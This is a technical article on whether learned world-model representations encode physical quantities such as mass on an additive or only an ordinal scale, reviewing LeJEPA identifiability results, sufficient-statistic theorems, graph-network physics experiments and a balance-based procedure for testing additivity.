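A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, trains an encoder to give similar readings to related views, such as two nearby video frames, without reconstructing pixels. The encoder could satisfy this objective perfectly by giving every frame the same reading. To prevent this, LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2025, adds a term to the objective that pushes the readings towards a standard Gaussian distribution with uncorrelated coordinates.

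Klindt and colleagues consider worlds with independent latents whose distribution is the same in both views. Each latent changes by a fixed function of its current value plus noise that doesn't depend on that value. For their main theorem, the latents are standard Gaussian variables and follow

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.9, a latent at 2 moves to 1.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44.

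Let h(z) be the encoder's output when the latents are z. Training minimises the average of |h(z′) − h(z)|², where z and z′ are the latents of two views, subject to h(z) having the standard Gaussian distribution. Because this constraint fixes the variance of the outputs, minimising the average squared distance between the two views' outputs is the same as maximising their correlation.

A linear reading, h(z) = z, has a correlation of ρ across the two views. To see what happens to a quadratic reading, take z² − 1, which has a mean of zero. Given z, the average of z′² − 1 is

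ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1),

so its correlation is only ρ². The cubic z³ − 3z has a correlation of ρ³. These expressions are Hermite polynomials, and the polynomial of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ. Polynomials of different degrees are also uncorrelated with each other, both within a view and across views. Any reading with a variance of one therefore divides into shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, one for each degree, and its correlation is

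w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

The shares sum to 1, so the correlation equals ρ only if all the variance is linear. If ρ is 0.9 and a tenth of a reading's variance is cubic while the rest is linear, the correlation is 0.883.

The best readings are therefore h(z) = Qz for some matrix Q. Q must be orthogonal, so it only rotates or reflects, because the coordinates of h(z) must be uncorrelated and each have variance one. For example, if the latents are standardised mass and speed, the two readings might be 0.6 × mass + 0.8 × speed and 0.8 × mass − 0.6 × speed. The readings also follow the same transition rule as the latents. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs with the Lean theorem prover, except for standard background results.

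The argument only works if ρ is below 1, which excludes attributes that never change, such as the mass of an ordinary cart. If ρ is 1, every ρᵈ is also 1, so nonlinear readings agree across the two views as well as linear ones do. An encoder could flip the sign of every reading between −1 and 1 and leave the rest alone. The distribution would still be exactly Gaussian and the views would still agree, but the readings would no longer rank the carts by mass. The theorem also assumes that each view reveals every latent, and a single frame doesn't reveal the mass of an ordinary cart.

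### Why only Gaussian latents work

Training selects the functions of a latent that change most slowly. For a latent with density p that changes continuously under noise of constant strength K, these functions φ satisfy

(K p φ′)′ / p = −λφ,

where λ is the rate at which φ loses its correlation with its earlier values. For linear recovery, φ = z must be a solution. Substituting it gives K p′/p = −λz, and integrating gives

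ln p = −λz²/(2K) + constant.

A linear readout can recover the latent exactly only if the latent's density is Gaussian with a mean of zero. For any other density, the slowest function is monotonic but curved.

Gaussian latents alone aren't sufficient when time moves in discrete steps. Flipping the sign of values between −1 and 1 before applying the usual transition keeps the latents Gaussian, but Klindt and colleagues note that it changes the process's slowest functions.

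The latents must also change at similar speeds. Suppose a slow latent has a ρ of 0.99 and a fast one has a ρ of 0.95. The square of the slow latent has a correlation of 0.98, so an encoder with two readings does better by encoding the slow latent and its square than by including the fast latent. This happened when the team trained encoders on latents with unequal speeds.

Training that comes close to the optimum still gives nearly linear readings. If the loss exceeds its linear minimum by δ and the covariance of the readings is within ε of the ideal, the average squared error is at most D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). For example, when ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, the bound is 0.11.

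### Experiments on simulated worlds and a robot arm

Klindt and colleagues first scrambled two Gaussian latents with functions such as a spiral, and LeJEPA recovered them up to rotation. The spiral leaves the Gaussian distribution intact, so the Gaussian term alone could not have undone it. In tests with more latents, a linear readout from the scrambled observations explained 73 to 78 percent of the latents' variance, while one from LeJEPA's outputs explained more than 99.9 percent for up to 2,048 latents. With 4,096 latents, LeJEPA's figure fell to 66 percent, but larger training batches raised it to 99.94 percent. When the team varied the shape of the latent distribution, linear recovery was best when the distribution was Gaussian.

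A simulated robot arm with two joints gave a less artificial test. With joint angles drawn from the Gaussian process, linear recovery reached 95 percent. With angles from a trained policy reaching for targets, a linear function of the angles never explained more than half of the variance in the latents. The arm and the rendering were the same in both conditions, so the scale of a model's latents can depend on how its training data were collected. But the policy's data broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the non-Gaussian distribution. In the best run on the policy's data, a linear readout from the latents still explained about 80 percent of the variance in each joint angle, so the readout alone would have made the latents seem more linear than they were.

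### Recovering individual latents

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) addresses the remaining rotation. Rotating a standard Gaussian leaves its distribution unchanged, so the rotation can't be identified from the distribution of the readings. DSReg instead uses information about which observed variables each latent affects. If position affects one set of pixels and colour affects another, a mixture of the two affects both. DSReg therefore searches for the rotation that leaves the fewest dependencies between readings and observations.

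The theorem requires that no two latents affect exactly the same set of observed variables, and that their effects don't cancel. The sets may overlap, so a light that changes every pixel is allowed. Under these conditions, each reading equals one standardised latent up to its sign. In experiments where two latents affected identical sets, DSReg separated the two from the other latents but not from each other. On encoders trained from pixels, DSReg matched a rotation fitted to the true latents, but all the scenes were simulated or rendered.

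This determines which latent a reading represents but adds no information about its scale. Mass and the logarithm of mass affect the same pixels, because a smooth rescaling with non-zero slope multiplies each dependency by a non-zero number. DSReg would therefore keep whichever one LeJEPA had already recovered.

### A world where the model recovers log mass

Suppose a world model is trained on images of algae tanks, and the mass m of algae in each tank grows and shrinks by random percentages. The masses are log-normal, meaning that ln m is Gaussian, with a median of 1 kilogram and a standard deviation of 1 for ln m. Suppose also that ln m follows LeJEPA's assumed transition. The images depend on m, but g can be any function that the encoder can undo, so it can include the step from ln m back to m. All the theorem's assumptions therefore hold with z = ln m, and the model recovers ln m up to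 sign.

Because the readings are logarithmic, adding two of them multiplies the masses, so tanks of 2 and 3 kilograms would seem to hold 6 kilograms in total instead of 5. The distance between two readings depends on the ratio of the masses, so a planner that minimises distance to a goal of 2 kilograms would treat 1 kilogram and 4 kilograms as equally far away.

"Linear recovery" therefore means that the readings are linear in the coordinate for which the assumed distribution and noise are simple. With a single latent, this coordinate depends only on an object's percentile in the training data. An object of median mass gets 0 and one at the 84th percentile gets 1 (or −1 if the sign is reversed), whatever their masses are in kilograms.

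Klindt and colleagues argue that real latents may often be close to Gaussian, because many are aggregates of smaller variables, and sums of many independent contributions tend towards a Gaussian. This favours the additive scale in some cases, such as a grain silo whose mass is roughly Gaussian because trucks add and remove many independent loads. But when a quantity goes through many random percentage changes, as the algae do, its logarithm is what tends towards a Gaussian. Pouring two containers together adds their amounts whether they hold grain or algae, so the way a quantity varies over time doesn't determine how it combines.

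Mass can't follow a Gaussian distribution exactly, because a Gaussian variable can be negative. A Gaussian approximates mass very well if masses average 10 kilograms with a standard deviation of 0.1 kilograms, but over such a narrow range the logarithm of mass is also nearly Gaussian.

The theorem does not cover combining objects. Its training pairs are two views of one scene, and they never include two tanks together with the tank that results from combining them. Training on such triples would not be enough to make the raw readings add, because a model can also compute correct totals from logarithms. The objective would have to require the readings themselves to sum.

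### Why compressing many parts favours sums

There is also a statistical reason to expect additive variables. A model can't store every detail of a system with many parts, and under some conditions sums are the only short summaries that keep all the important information.

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that contains everything the data reveal about an unknown parameter θ. For a Gaussian with unknown mean and variance, the sum of the observations and the sum of their squares are enough, however many observations there are. The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, which Koopman (1936) published in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic* and two others found independently, states when this is possible. It concerns independent observations from the same distribution. If a summary of fixed length is sufficient for any number of observations, the distribution must have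 the form

P(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) = exp(f(θ) · Σ g(xᵢ)) ∏ h(xᵢ) / Z(θ),

and Σ g(xᵢ) is a sufficient statistic. Here f and g may be vectors of fixed length, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Sums appear because the log-probability of independent observations is a sum with one term per observation. The summary has to determine how this sum varies with θ. Under smoothness conditions, a fixed-length summary can do so only if every term is built from the same few functions g.

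In a gas at equilibrium, for example, the probability of a molecule's state falls exponentially with its energy, at a rate set by the temperature. To infer the temperature from a known number of molecules, a model therefore needs only their total energy, which is the additive quantity physicists use.

The theorem also requires that the range of possible values not depend on θ. If observations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown limit θ, the largest observation is a sufficient statistic, and no rescaling turns taking the maximum into addition. *An extension of the Pitman–Koopman Theorem* (Jeffreys, 1960) covers discrete observations and parameters, but still needs a condition on whether certain equations have solutions.

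John Wentworth relaxed the other conditions in *generalizing koopman pitman darmois*, using a result about functional equations from *The Additive Summary Equation*. If the variables are independent but have different distributions, a sufficient summary of D numbers still implies a sum, but each variable has its own function gᵢ and up to D variables may be exceptions. The variables may also influence one another through a sparse network. If each has at most k neighbours (its direct causes and effects, and the other causes of those effects), there are fewer than k²D exceptions. For example, with k = 6 and D = 10, fewer than 360 variables out of a million could be exceptions. But in a network, each term of the sum depends on a variable and its direct causes, much as the energy of carts joined by springs includes a term for each connected pair.

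It is less clear that this helps explain what models learn. Wentworth had hoped to connect the theorem to his account of natural concepts as information that many parts of a system share. *Natural Abstractions* (Erik, Leon and Lawrence) reports that he found his proof was wrong and put an 80 percent chance on the whole statement being false. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) later gave conditions under which one agent's latents are a function of another's, but such a function need not preserve sums.

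Where the theorem applies, it shows that some additive summary exists, but that summary may not be a sum of the quantity of interest, and a model's raw latent need not be additive. If the algae's masses are log-normal with a known spread and an unknown median, the sufficient statistic is the sum of their logarithms. Two tanks holding 1 and 4 kilograms then have the same summary as two tanks holding 2 kilograms each, although the totals are 5 and 4 kilograms. Any invertible function of a sufficient statistic is also sufficient, so a model could store the logarithm of a total instead of the total.

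*KPD is a weak obstruction* argues that independence isn't needed to get sums. If the order of the observations doesn't affect an inference, the summary can still be built from the sum of the values, the sum of their squares and so on. For masses of 2 and 3 kilograms, these two sums are 5 and 13, which are enough to recover both masses. Sums are therefore a more general form of summary but weaker evidence of an additive quantity, since the same two sums also give the product of the masses, (5² − 13)/2 = 6. With many objects, keeping only the first few sums requires a further assumption.

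### Learned representations as measurements

*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats each learned reading as a measurement of one or more hidden causal variables, and calls the function from the variables to the reading a measurement function. A set of readings is "causally valid" for a particular calculation if substituting the readings for the true variables leaves the result unchanged. This condition closely resembles Suppes and Zinnes's rule that a meaningful statement keeps its truth value under every permissible transformation, but applies to one calculation at a time.

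Readings that are correct up to an invertible function are enough for some calculations. Researchers can use them to adjust for a confounder, a variable that influences both a treatment and its outcome, because holding the logarithm of mass fixed also holds mass fixed. The readings also preserve mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. But they don't determine the average effect of a treatment when the treatment or the outcome is latent.

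For example, suppose two fertilised plants weigh 1 and 9 kilograms and two unfertilised plants weigh 4 kilograms each. The fertilised plants have the higher average mass, 5 kilograms against 4. But the average natural logarithm of mass is 1.10 for the fertilised plants and 1.39 for the unfertilised ones, so a model that represented log mass would estimate the opposite effect for fertiliser.

Yao and colleagues also propose T-MEX, a score for learned representations. For each true variable and each reading, a statistical test checks whether the reading depends on the variable when the other variables are held fixed. The score counts how often the results disagree with the dependencies that the theory predicts, so lower is better. The team deliberately left the form of the measurement function out of the score, although they note that it could be extended to include assumptions about that form.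 A reading of mass and a reading of log mass depend on the same variable, so both could score perfectly, even though only the reading of mass would give the correct average effect of the fertiliser.

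## Networks that infer masses, charges and forces from interactions

Scenes in which objects collide or attract each other contain evidence about how objects combine, which LeJEPA's training pairs lack because each pair shows one scene twice. For example, when two neighbours pull on a body, its acceleration is the sum of the accelerations each would cause alone.

Several networks that use such data represent each object separately. Most follow a design called an interaction network, in which one small network computes a vector for the effect of one object on another. The program adds the vectors from all of an object's neighbours, and a second small network combines the total with the object's own state to predict its motion. Because the program applies the same two networks to every object, a model trained on six balls can also run on nine.

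The addition in this design is hard-coded, so training can't change it. Chang, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *A Compositional Object-Based Approach to Learning Physical Dynamics*, describe a similar model, the Neural Physics Engine, and say they require effects to be "additive as forces are". Their model also receives each ball's mass as an input, which is always 1, 5 or 25. To infer an unknown mass, they try all three values and keep the one that gives the best predictions. This method identifies the correct mass about 90 percent of the time, but the researchers supplied both the three values and their scale.

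### A latent variable for mass without labels

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Latent Physical Properties Using Perception-Prediction Networks*, left the masses out of the input. Their model has a perception network and a prediction network, both built from interaction networks. The perception network takes the positions and velocities of six balls in a box over 50 frames and computes 15 numbers for each ball. The prediction network takes those numbers and a new starting arrangement of the same balls, and predicts the next 24 frames. Training penalises errors in the predicted motion and never uses the true masses.

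The simulated masses ranged from 0.25 to 4, sampled uniformly on a log scale. The outcomes of elastic collisions depend only on mass ratios, so one ball in every scene had a mass of 1 as a reference. The program subtracted the reference ball's 15 numbers from every ball's.

After the network was trained on a million scenes, 99 percent of the variance in the 15 numbers lay along one direction. Position along that direction explained 94 percent of the variance in the logarithm of mass. In another set of scenes, the balls also differed in their coefficient of restitution, the ratio of two balls' separation speed to their approach speed. For those scenes, one direction explained 90 percent of the variance in log mass and another explained 81 percent of the variance in restitution.

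These percentages are weaker evidence for a logarithm than they seem. With masses spread this way between 0.25 and 4, even a latent exactly proportional to mass would explain 89 percent of the variance in log mass.

A test with masses from 1/32 to 32 is more informative. The estimates stayed reasonable far outside the training range, although they were too low for heavy balls and too high for light ones. If the latent had been proportional to mass, the same conversion would have given an estimate in the tens of billions for a ball of mass 32.

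The errors suggest that the latent may not be exactly logarithmic either. When a ball of mass 1 hits a resting ball of mass m head-on, the collision multiplies the first ball's velocity by (1 − m)/(1 + m). This factor is 0.6 for a mass of 1/4, 0 for a mass of 1 and −0.6 for a mass of 4. Over the training range, a straight line in log mass explains more than 99 percent of the factor's variance, but the factor levels off for extreme masses. A latent that followed it would put a ball of mass 32 at about 8, an error in the same direction as Zheng and colleagues found.

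The design makes it natural for the program to learn the logarithm of mass, because collisions reveal mass ratios and subtracting one log mass from another gives the logarithm of their ratio. As with the algae tanks, adding two such readings would correspond to multiplying the masses. The program adds the effects of neighbours on a ball but never adds the masses of two balls. No scene joined two balls into one, so training did not favour readings that add.

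The other hidden properties don't combine by addition in these simulations. When two balls collide, the simulator uses the larger of their two coefficients of restitution. In a third set of scenes, springs connect the balls, and each spring's stiffness is the product of the two balls' "spring charges". The main latent was again logarithmic, explaining 95 percent of the variance in log spring charge.

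### A latent variable for the product of two charges

In *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks*, Poulsen Nautrup, Metger and colleagues (2020) tried to separate hidden properties by using them to answer different questions. An encoder network receives data on how two particles with unknown masses and charges each move after a standard mass hits them and when they are near a standard charge. Four decoder networks then each compute the angle of a shot that will send a particle into a hole. Two of the answers depend only on one particle's mass, and the other two also depend on the electric force between the particles. Training penalises both wrong angles and the amount of information passed from the encoder to each decoder.

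One of the three latent variables was linear in the first particle's mass, another was linear in the second particle's mass, and the third roughly followed the product of the two charges. The decoders need only this product, because the charges affect the electric force between the particles only through it.

However, the product doesn't determine the total charge. Charges of 2 and 3 have the same product as charges of 1 and 6, but their totals are 5 and 7, so no rescaling can turn the product into the total. Products do add if one particle stays the same. With a fixed charge of 3, charges of 2 and 4 give products of 6 and 12, and their combined charge of 6 gives 18. But the units in which this measures charge depend on the fixed particle.

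With three particles, the pairwise products can determine the separate charges, except for their overall sign. If the products are 6, 10 and 15, the square of the charge common to the first two pairs is 6 × 10 / 15 = 4, so that charge is 2 or −2. The other two are then 3 and 5, or −3 and −5.

Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues separated the charges differently, by giving each particle its own encoder. Neither encoder had enough data to compute the product of the charges, so each had to pass on its own particle's charge. But the team describes the latents only as "a monotonic function of" the charges, which guarantees no more than a ranking.

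The masses came out on a better scale, but it isn't clear why, since the decoders could have worked with log masses too. The random noise that training adds to each latent may have influenced the scale, because noise of a fixed size favours spreading out the masses for which the correct angle changes fastest. Even if the latent is linear in mass, the value that corresponds to zero mass is unknown. None of the shots involves two particles stuck together, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model can add masses.

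### Why summed messages match forces

Graph networks generalise the interaction network. They represent objects as nodes and interactions as edges, and each edge carries a vector called a message. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (Cranmer, Xu and colleagues, 2019) sketches a proof that these messages must match physical forces up to a linear transformation.

Suppose that neighbour k exerts a force fₖ on a body and that the network computes a message eₖ for it. Let φ be the function that turns the summed messages into the net force. If the predictions are perfect, φ(e₁) = f₁ when only the first neighbour is present, and likewise for the second. With both present,

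φ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂).

This is Cauchy's equation for vectors, so φ must be linear. If messages have as many components as forces and φ is invertible, each message is a linear transformation of the force.

Summing the messages doesn't determine which linear transformation relates them to the forces. Suppose a force with components (x, y) produces the message (x + y, x − y). Forces of (3, 1) and (1, 2) then give messages of (4, 2) and (3, −1), which sum to (7, 1). The net force can be recovered from this sum, since its components are (7 + 1)/2 = 4 and (7 − 1)/2 = 3. Any other invertible matrix would also work. Cubing each component would not, because pairs of forces with the same net force could give different message sums.

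The proof assumes correct predictions for any number of neighbours. If every training scene has four particles, each particle always receives three messages. Every message could then include the same constant vector c, and φ could subtract 3c from the total. The zero point of the messages is therefore undetermined, as in the two-pendulum example, where the number of pendulums never changed.

The transformation can also depend on the receiving body, because the network that computes φ has access to that body's state. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, repeated the experiments and found that the receiver's mass was missing from the messages for two gravity-like forces. Those messages correspond to accelerations, which add just as forces do because every force on a body is divided by the same mass.

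In the 2019 experiments, Cranmer and colleagues trained networks on simulations of six bodies with known masses and on a hanging string. They limited the messages to two components in two dimensions and three in three dimensions, and the messages matched linear combinations of the force components. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. For a force that falls off as 1/r in two dimensions, it found that one message component was

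(0.46 m₂Δy − 1.55 m₂Δx)/r²,

where m₂ is the mass of the other body, r is the distance to it, and Δx and Δy are the components of that distance. This is the correct law, with the two components of the force mixed together. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, recovered Newton's inverse-square law in three dimensions in the same way.

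The 2020 experiments also show that summing the messages isn't enough to make them readable. The team fitted the most variable message components to linear combinations of the true force components. The table gives the share of variance that the fit explained.

| Force | 100 message components | As many components as dimensions | 100 components, with a penalty on their size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/r, two dimensions | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
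| 1/r², three dimensions | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 |
| Springs, two dimensions | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges, two dimensions | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

This difference doesn't show up in prediction error. In the replication by Tan and colleagues, the average error for the inverse-square force was 24.1 with 100 message components and 25.3 with two. The low figures in the table also don't prove that the messages lack the forces, because the fit predicts messages from forces, not forces from messages. A long message could contain the force and still score low because it also contains much else.

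### Masses from orbits and from a dusty plasma

In those experiments the networks received the masses as inputs. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) instead inferred the masses from 30 years of positions for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons). Their graph network has one adjustable number per body. It computes a force for each pair of bodies, adds the forces on each body and divides the total by that body's number to get its acceleration.

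The design also makes the forces within a pair equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires. If two bodies interact alone, the ratio of their numbers must then be the inverse of the ratio of their accelerations, which is Mach's definition of mass. Squaring the numbers would give the wrong accelerations, so the design imposes a ratio scale. The team set the unit by giving the Sun the number 1. Because the masses differ so widely, the program adjusts the logarithm of each number. The raw parameters are therefore log masses, although the model computes with the masses themselves.

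The inferred masses were off by 9.1 percent on average. Symbolic regression on the pair forces then gave Newton's law of gravitation. When the team replaced the force network with this formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 percent. The error was largest for bodies that barely affect the others, such as Mercury, Venus and Saturn's small moon Phoebe. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so its mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies.

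The design adds forces but leaves open how force depends on mass. The force recovered by regression is proportional to each mass, so neighbouring bodies with masses of 1 and 2 pull a distant body as hard as one body of mass 3 would. If the pull had grown with the square of the mass, the pair would have pulled with a strength of 5 and the single body with 9. Mass is therefore additive in this model because the sum was built in and the proportionality was learned.

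In *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (2023), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues tracked 9 to 18 charged plastic spheres floating in a plasma, an ionised gas. Ions flowing past each sphere leave a wake below it, so two spheres at different heights can exert unequal forces on each other, and assuming Newton's third law would have been wrong. For each sphere, the model adds up the forces from every other sphere, a force from the surroundings and drag.

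The model uses each sphere's average height to tell the spheres apart. Heavier spheres float lower, so this input gives only the order of their masses. Two spheres at the same height should exert equal and opposite forces on each other, so their accelerations give their mass ratio, which was 2.6 for one pair. Yu and colleagues also obtained a separate charge for each sphere by fitting all the pairs together.

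The model explained more than 99 percent of the variance in acceleration on data it had not seen. This confirms only the total force, since an error in one of the three parts could offset an error in another. So the team estimated each mass again from the drag, which depends on a sphere's diameter, and the two estimates agreed well. The masses were good enough to test a theory that charge grows as mass to the power of 1/3, which would have been impossible with only a ranking of masses and charges. The fitted powers ranged from 0.30 to 0.80.

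### Should designers build addition in?

In all of these models, the researchers wrote the sum over neighbours into the program, so none of the results shows that a network discovered that forces add.

There are good reasons to build addition into a model, since forces add in Newtonian mechanics and a model that adds them can handle more objects than it was trained on. Chang and colleagues trained on three to five balls and tested on six to eight. Their model's squared velocity errors were about 3 to 10 times smaller than those of two alternatives. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of addition. One alternative, a general-purpose recurrent network, neither added vectors nor processed pairs of objects separately. The other added vectors but computed each one from a single neighbour instead of a pair, and it also did badly.

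Addition also makes formulas easier to find. Cranmer and colleagues give an example with a billion candidate formulas each for the pair function and the function applied to the total. Fitting the two functions separately means considering two billion formulas, instead of the 10¹⁸ combinations in a joint search.

Designers still have to decide which energies the network adds. Adding only one energy per object would give the wrong total for carts joined by springs. The 2020 team's network avoids this problem by adding one energy for each particle and one for each pair. For charged particles, symbolic regression on the pair term gave 0.0019 q₁q₂/r, which has the correct form.

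When nobody knows the true law, researchers can test a built-in sum by its predictions. The same team used simulated data to predict how much the density around clumps of dark matter exceeds the average. A formula based on a learned sum over neighbouring clumps had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists designed by hand. The hand-designed formula also contained a sum, so the improvement is stronger evidence for the new terms in the sum than for using a sum at all.

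Recent work keeps the built-in sum. *Topology-Adaptive Seismic Response Prediction of Interconnected Structural Systems* (2026) uses it to predict how connected structures move in an earthquake, passing messages only once per time step so that each message corresponds to one physical connection. The review *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) still interprets messages as forces and describes recovering laws from them by limiting the number of message components.

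Tan and colleagues started with 100 message components and removed the least variable ones during training until the number of components matched the number of dimensions in the system. For four kinds of force in two dimensions, they recovered the correct form for all eight components, although one formula had a small extra constant and another omitted one direction. Without removing components, they succeeded for only four of the eight.

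They contrast this with a 2025 study in which Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, a general-purpose kind of network, on planetary motion. The transformers predicted orbits accurately, but their predictions implied different force laws for different samples. Even if each law ranked the planets' masses correctly, no single rescaling would recover the masses from all of them.

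## How to test a model for additive structure

A network with a built-in sum adds whatever its designers chose. But if a model learns from video without one, an investigator has to infer from its predictions whether it treats mass as an additive quantity or only as a ranking. The axioms for a pan balance suit this task because they concern only which of two loads is heavier, and a model that predicts video of a balance gives a result for any two loads we can draw.

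The table sets out a five-step procedure. Applying the whole procedure to a world model is an inference from measurement theory, but several steps use methods published for other purposes.

| Step | What the investigator does | Where the method comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | Picks the objects and one way of joining them | Inference from the axioms |
| Order | Records which of two loads the model predicts to be heavier | Psychologists' studies of choices; using predicted video is an inference |
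| Check | Tests monotonicity, associativity and indifference to the order of joining | Published statistical tests of axioms |
| Fit | Finds one rescaling that makes the readings add for some joined objects | Inference from the representation and uniqueness theorems |
| Test | Applies that rescaling to new and larger combinations | Standard practice in machine learning, and additivity tests in computer science |

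### From a simulated balance to a scale

Suppose a model has learned from video of coloured blocks on a balance, and the investigator picks ten blocks. Joining two blocks means putting them in the same pan. The investigator has to choose this definition before the test, because a different set of numbers might add under another operation. Copies are easy to make, since a program can draw the same block twice.

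To find which of two loads the model treats as heavier, the investigator gives it opening frames of a balance with one load in each pan and records which pan falls in the predicted frames. Swapping the loads shows whether the predictions favour one side. The investigator can also release the same compressed spring against each load and record how far the load slides, since the heavier one should travel a shorter distance.

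These two orderings may disagree even if the model holds one consistent set of masses. Economists face a similar problem with people who choose one option but put a higher price on the other. In earlier experiments, 45 percent of results fell outside the range that stable preferences allow under strict assumptions about noise. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) shows that many of these mismatches could be due to chance. Under the same assumptions, roughly 80 to 90 percent of experiments were consistent with stable preferences in statistical tests.

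Ten blocks form 45 pairs, and for each pair the investigator could add any of the 8 other blocks to both pans, so monotonicity alone gives 360 checks. Checking associativity requires opening frames that show the blocks being joined in stages. One video glues the red block to the blue one and then adds the green one, while another glues the blue block to the green one and then adds the red one. The two piles should balance. Testing directly whether the order of joining matters takes only two blocks, and a video model could easily fail this test if recent frames affect its latent state more than earlier ones.

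Next comes the rescaling. If h(x) is the latent reading for load x, the investigator looks for one strictly increasing function g that makes

g(h(x ∘ y)) = g(h(x)) + g(h(y))

as nearly true as possible for some of the joined loads. Shrinking g towards zero would make the errors as small as we like, so the investigator also requires g to equal 1 for one chosen block. The true masses don't enter the calculation.

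The final step is to keep g fixed and apply it to combinations that were not used to fit it. A flexible g fitted only to light piles provides no information about the readings of heavy ones. A better test therefore fits g on piles of one to ten copies of a single block, then applies it to mixed piles of other blocks in the same weight range. Testing heavier piles requires a formula for g, such as the exponential. A failure there is harder to interpret, because the formula may be wrong or the model may predict badly outside its training data.

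### A case that passes and a case that fails

Suppose a model's readings are again 0 for a 1-kilogram block, 0.69 for a 2-kilogram block and 1.10 for the two together. The exponentials of these readings are about 1, 2 and 3, so they add even though the raw readings don't.

This is weak evidence by itself, because other rescalings also work. Adding 0.41 to every reading gives 0.41, 1.10 and 1.51, and the first two of these sum to the third. On that scale the heavier block weighs 2.7 times as much as the lighter one instead of twice as much. New piles can tell the two rescalings apart:

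| New pile | Reading if exponentials add | Reading if shifted readings add |
|---|---|---|
| Two 1-kilogram blocks | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| One 1-kilogram block and two 2-kilogram blocks | 1.61 | 2.20 |

If the model's readings for these piles are 0.69 and 1.61, the exponential has passed two tests that it could have failed.

In another model's predictions, two copies of block a balance one copy of block b, and two copies of b balance three copies of a. If a is assigned the value 1, the first result makes b equal to 2, so two copies of b should equal 4, but the second result makes them equal to 3. No additive scale fits these predictions, and rescaling the latent readings can't change that, because the contradiction is in the predicted comparisons. The model could still rank a and b correctly.

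More comparisons would show which axiom fails. Monotonicity and associativity imply that if two copies of a balance b, then four copies of a balance two copies of b. If the model's predictions violate this, one of those two axioms fails. If the predictions are consistent with it, transitivity requires four copies of a to balance three copies of a, which contradicts positivity. For a larger set of comparisons, linear programming can check whether any positive numbers for the blocks satisfy all of them.

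The contradiction also assumes that the balance results are exact. If b weighs 1.67 times as much as a, each comparison is off by only a third of a, and an insensitive model might predict a level balance both times. The investigator can check for this by using more copies. If the model predicts that four copies of b balance both eight copies of a and six copies of a, at least one of those predictions must be off by at least one a. Insensitivity can't explain that error if the model also predicts that four copies of a outweigh three.

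### Why an accurate readout is not enough

A linear readout gets its additive scale from the labels used to fit it. A high score may also be weak evidence of what the model learned. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, fitted readouts to six untrained world models, and the readouts' correlations with a pendulum's energy ranged from 0.17 to 0.91. A network with random weights still passes on information from its input, and a flexible readout can compute energy from that information.

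The score also depends on the type of readout. In *LeHami* (2026), a linear readout of a pendulum's angular velocity had an R² of 0.448. A readout that averaged the labels of the 25 most similar cases had an R² of 0.975 on the same latent variables. So a poor linear fit doesn't show that information is missing. But the averaging readout can't return a value above its largest label, so it can't test whether quantities still add up in piles larger than the labelled ones.

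The investigator can run the whole procedure on copies of the network with random weights to see how often it detects additive structure that training didn't produce. Freezing the trained model's weights while fitting the readout prevents the labels from changing the latent variable under test. The investigator can also train a matched model in a world where the law doesn't hold, as Bao did with a pendulum that loses energy. For mass, this could be a simulated balance on which only the heaviest block in each pan counts, and a test that finds addition there is faulty.

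The investigator also needs to intervene on the variable, because none of these safeguards shows that the model uses it. Suppose the readings are natural logarithms of mass in kilograms, and a 1-kilogram block shares a pan with a 2-kilogram block. Changing the lighter block's reading from 0 to 0.41 inside the model corresponds to raising its mass to 1.5 kilograms. If the predictions depend on the masses, the model should predict that the pan balances 3.5 kilograms instead of 3. If they depend only on which block is heavier, they should stay the same, because 0.41 is still below the heavier block's reading of 0.69. Random changes of the same size elsewhere in the latent state provide a comparison, since any disturbance might affect the predictions.

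### Testing axioms on noisy results

If we take the axioms literally, a single violation among the 360 monotonicity checks would prove that no exact additive scale exists. Every trained network makes some errors, so every network would fail this test. Luce still considered error an unresolved issue for the theory in 1996. *Educational assessment without numbers* notes the complaint that the theory leaves out measurement error, but follows Heilmann in treating its theorems as tools for investigating whether numbers can represent a concept. On this view, we use the axioms to determine what to check and need statistics to decide how many failures are too many.

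Karabatsos (2005), in *The exchangeable multinomial model as an approach to testing deterministic axioms*, estimates the share of responses that satisfy an axiom. The method tests whether the data rule out a share of at least 99.9, 99, 95, 75 or 50 percent. It rejects a share if the Bayes factor, which measures how much the data change the odds of one hypothesis against another, is below 1/10. Karabatsos applied the method to 16 axioms, including one that closely resembles joining, under which the value of receiving two gambles together is the sum of their separate values.

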